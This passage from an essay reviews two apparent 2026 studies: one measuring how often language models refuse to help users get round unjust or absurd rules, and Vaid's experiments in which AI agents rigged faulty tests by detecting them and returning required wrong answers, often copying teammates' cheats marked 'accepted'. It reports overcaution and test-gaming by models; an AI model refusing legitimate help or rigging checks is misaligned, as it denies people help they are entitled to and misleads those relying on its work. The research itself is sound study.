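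Lazar's lab has found a different fault in more recent models. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. In a few requests, which served as a control, the rule was fair. In the rest, the rule was unjust or absurd, the authority behind it was illegitimate, or the user had a good reason for an exception. For example, a user might want to get round a housing policy that discriminates against families.

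The researchers sent the requests to 18 model versions from seven families. The models declined to help in 75 percent of the cases where the rule did not deserve obedience. Excluding requests for information that might be dangerous in its own right, the refusal rate was still about 60 percent. In more than half of all these refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience but still declined to help.

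The models differed widely. Versions of GPT-5.4 helped with at most 11 percent of the requests about bad rules. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent, but it also helped a third of the users who wanted to evade fair rules, so it was more permissive but not much better at telling bad rules from fair ones. Claude and Gemini were the best at making that distinction.

Lazar blames this on companies' safety training and thinks the models can do better. He may be right, but this explanation is in some tension with his essay, which treats the models' skill at deciding what to refuse as evidence that they are "preternaturally capable" at a certain kind of moral reasoning.

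The study has no human baseline, and any comparison would depend heavily on which people were chosen. A good friend would probably help the family get around the housing policy, while a clerk at the housing office probably wouldn't, and might be right to hesitate after hearing only one side.

### Does conduct match the advice?

Lazar's lab has mostly studied whether models recognise and understand moral reasons, rather than whether they act on them.

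Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested conduct directly in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. An agent is a single session of a model that can read files, write code and submit its work. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Its instructions were not to rig the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not finish the task properly. An agent could pass by writing code that detected the test and returned the wrong answer the test required.

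Agents running a model called gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better than rejection if they came early. When the cheat had no label, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 82 percent when the record already showed it as accepted.

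The 94 percent figure is for one model. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after a single accepted cheat, though the increase was not always as large. The rate rose from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this, which would fit Anthropic's finding that training on ethical deliberation made earlier Claude models misbehave less often.

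Vaid's experiments had no human participants, so they can't show that models behave worse than people. Psychologists have long known that people, too, break rules more readily after seeing others do it, and Vaid draws on that research to explain the result. If a few hundred programmers had the same faulty test, a deadline and a record of a colleague getting away with cheating, some of them would surely cheat, but nobody knows whether it would be 20 percent or 90.

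Vaid did not ask the agents for moral advice, so the results don't measure a gap between advice and conduct either. But the agents broke a rule in their instructions, and any of these models would very probably tell a programmer who asked that rigging a test is wrong. If so, there is a gap between what gpt-5.6-luna would recommend and what it does when a teammate seems to have got away with cheating. People often fail to follow their own advice too. To find out whether the gap is wider in models or in people, researchers would have to measure the advice and conduct of both on the same task.

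Vaid's agents copied cheats, while the models in *Blind Refusal* would not help users break even absurd rules. The same tendency might explain both, though neither study tests this. A model that gives too much weight to signs of official approval would defend a bad rule because an authority had made it, and would copy a cheat because the record showed it had been accepted. In their written reasoning, the agents often cited this acceptance as their reason for copying, although such reasoning does not always reveal what caused the behaviour. Telling agents that work would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat, even though they were working alone and had seen no cheating.

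Claude had a clean record in these experiments, but Claude models are not always more honest than GPT models. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheating far more often than GPT-5.5 did.
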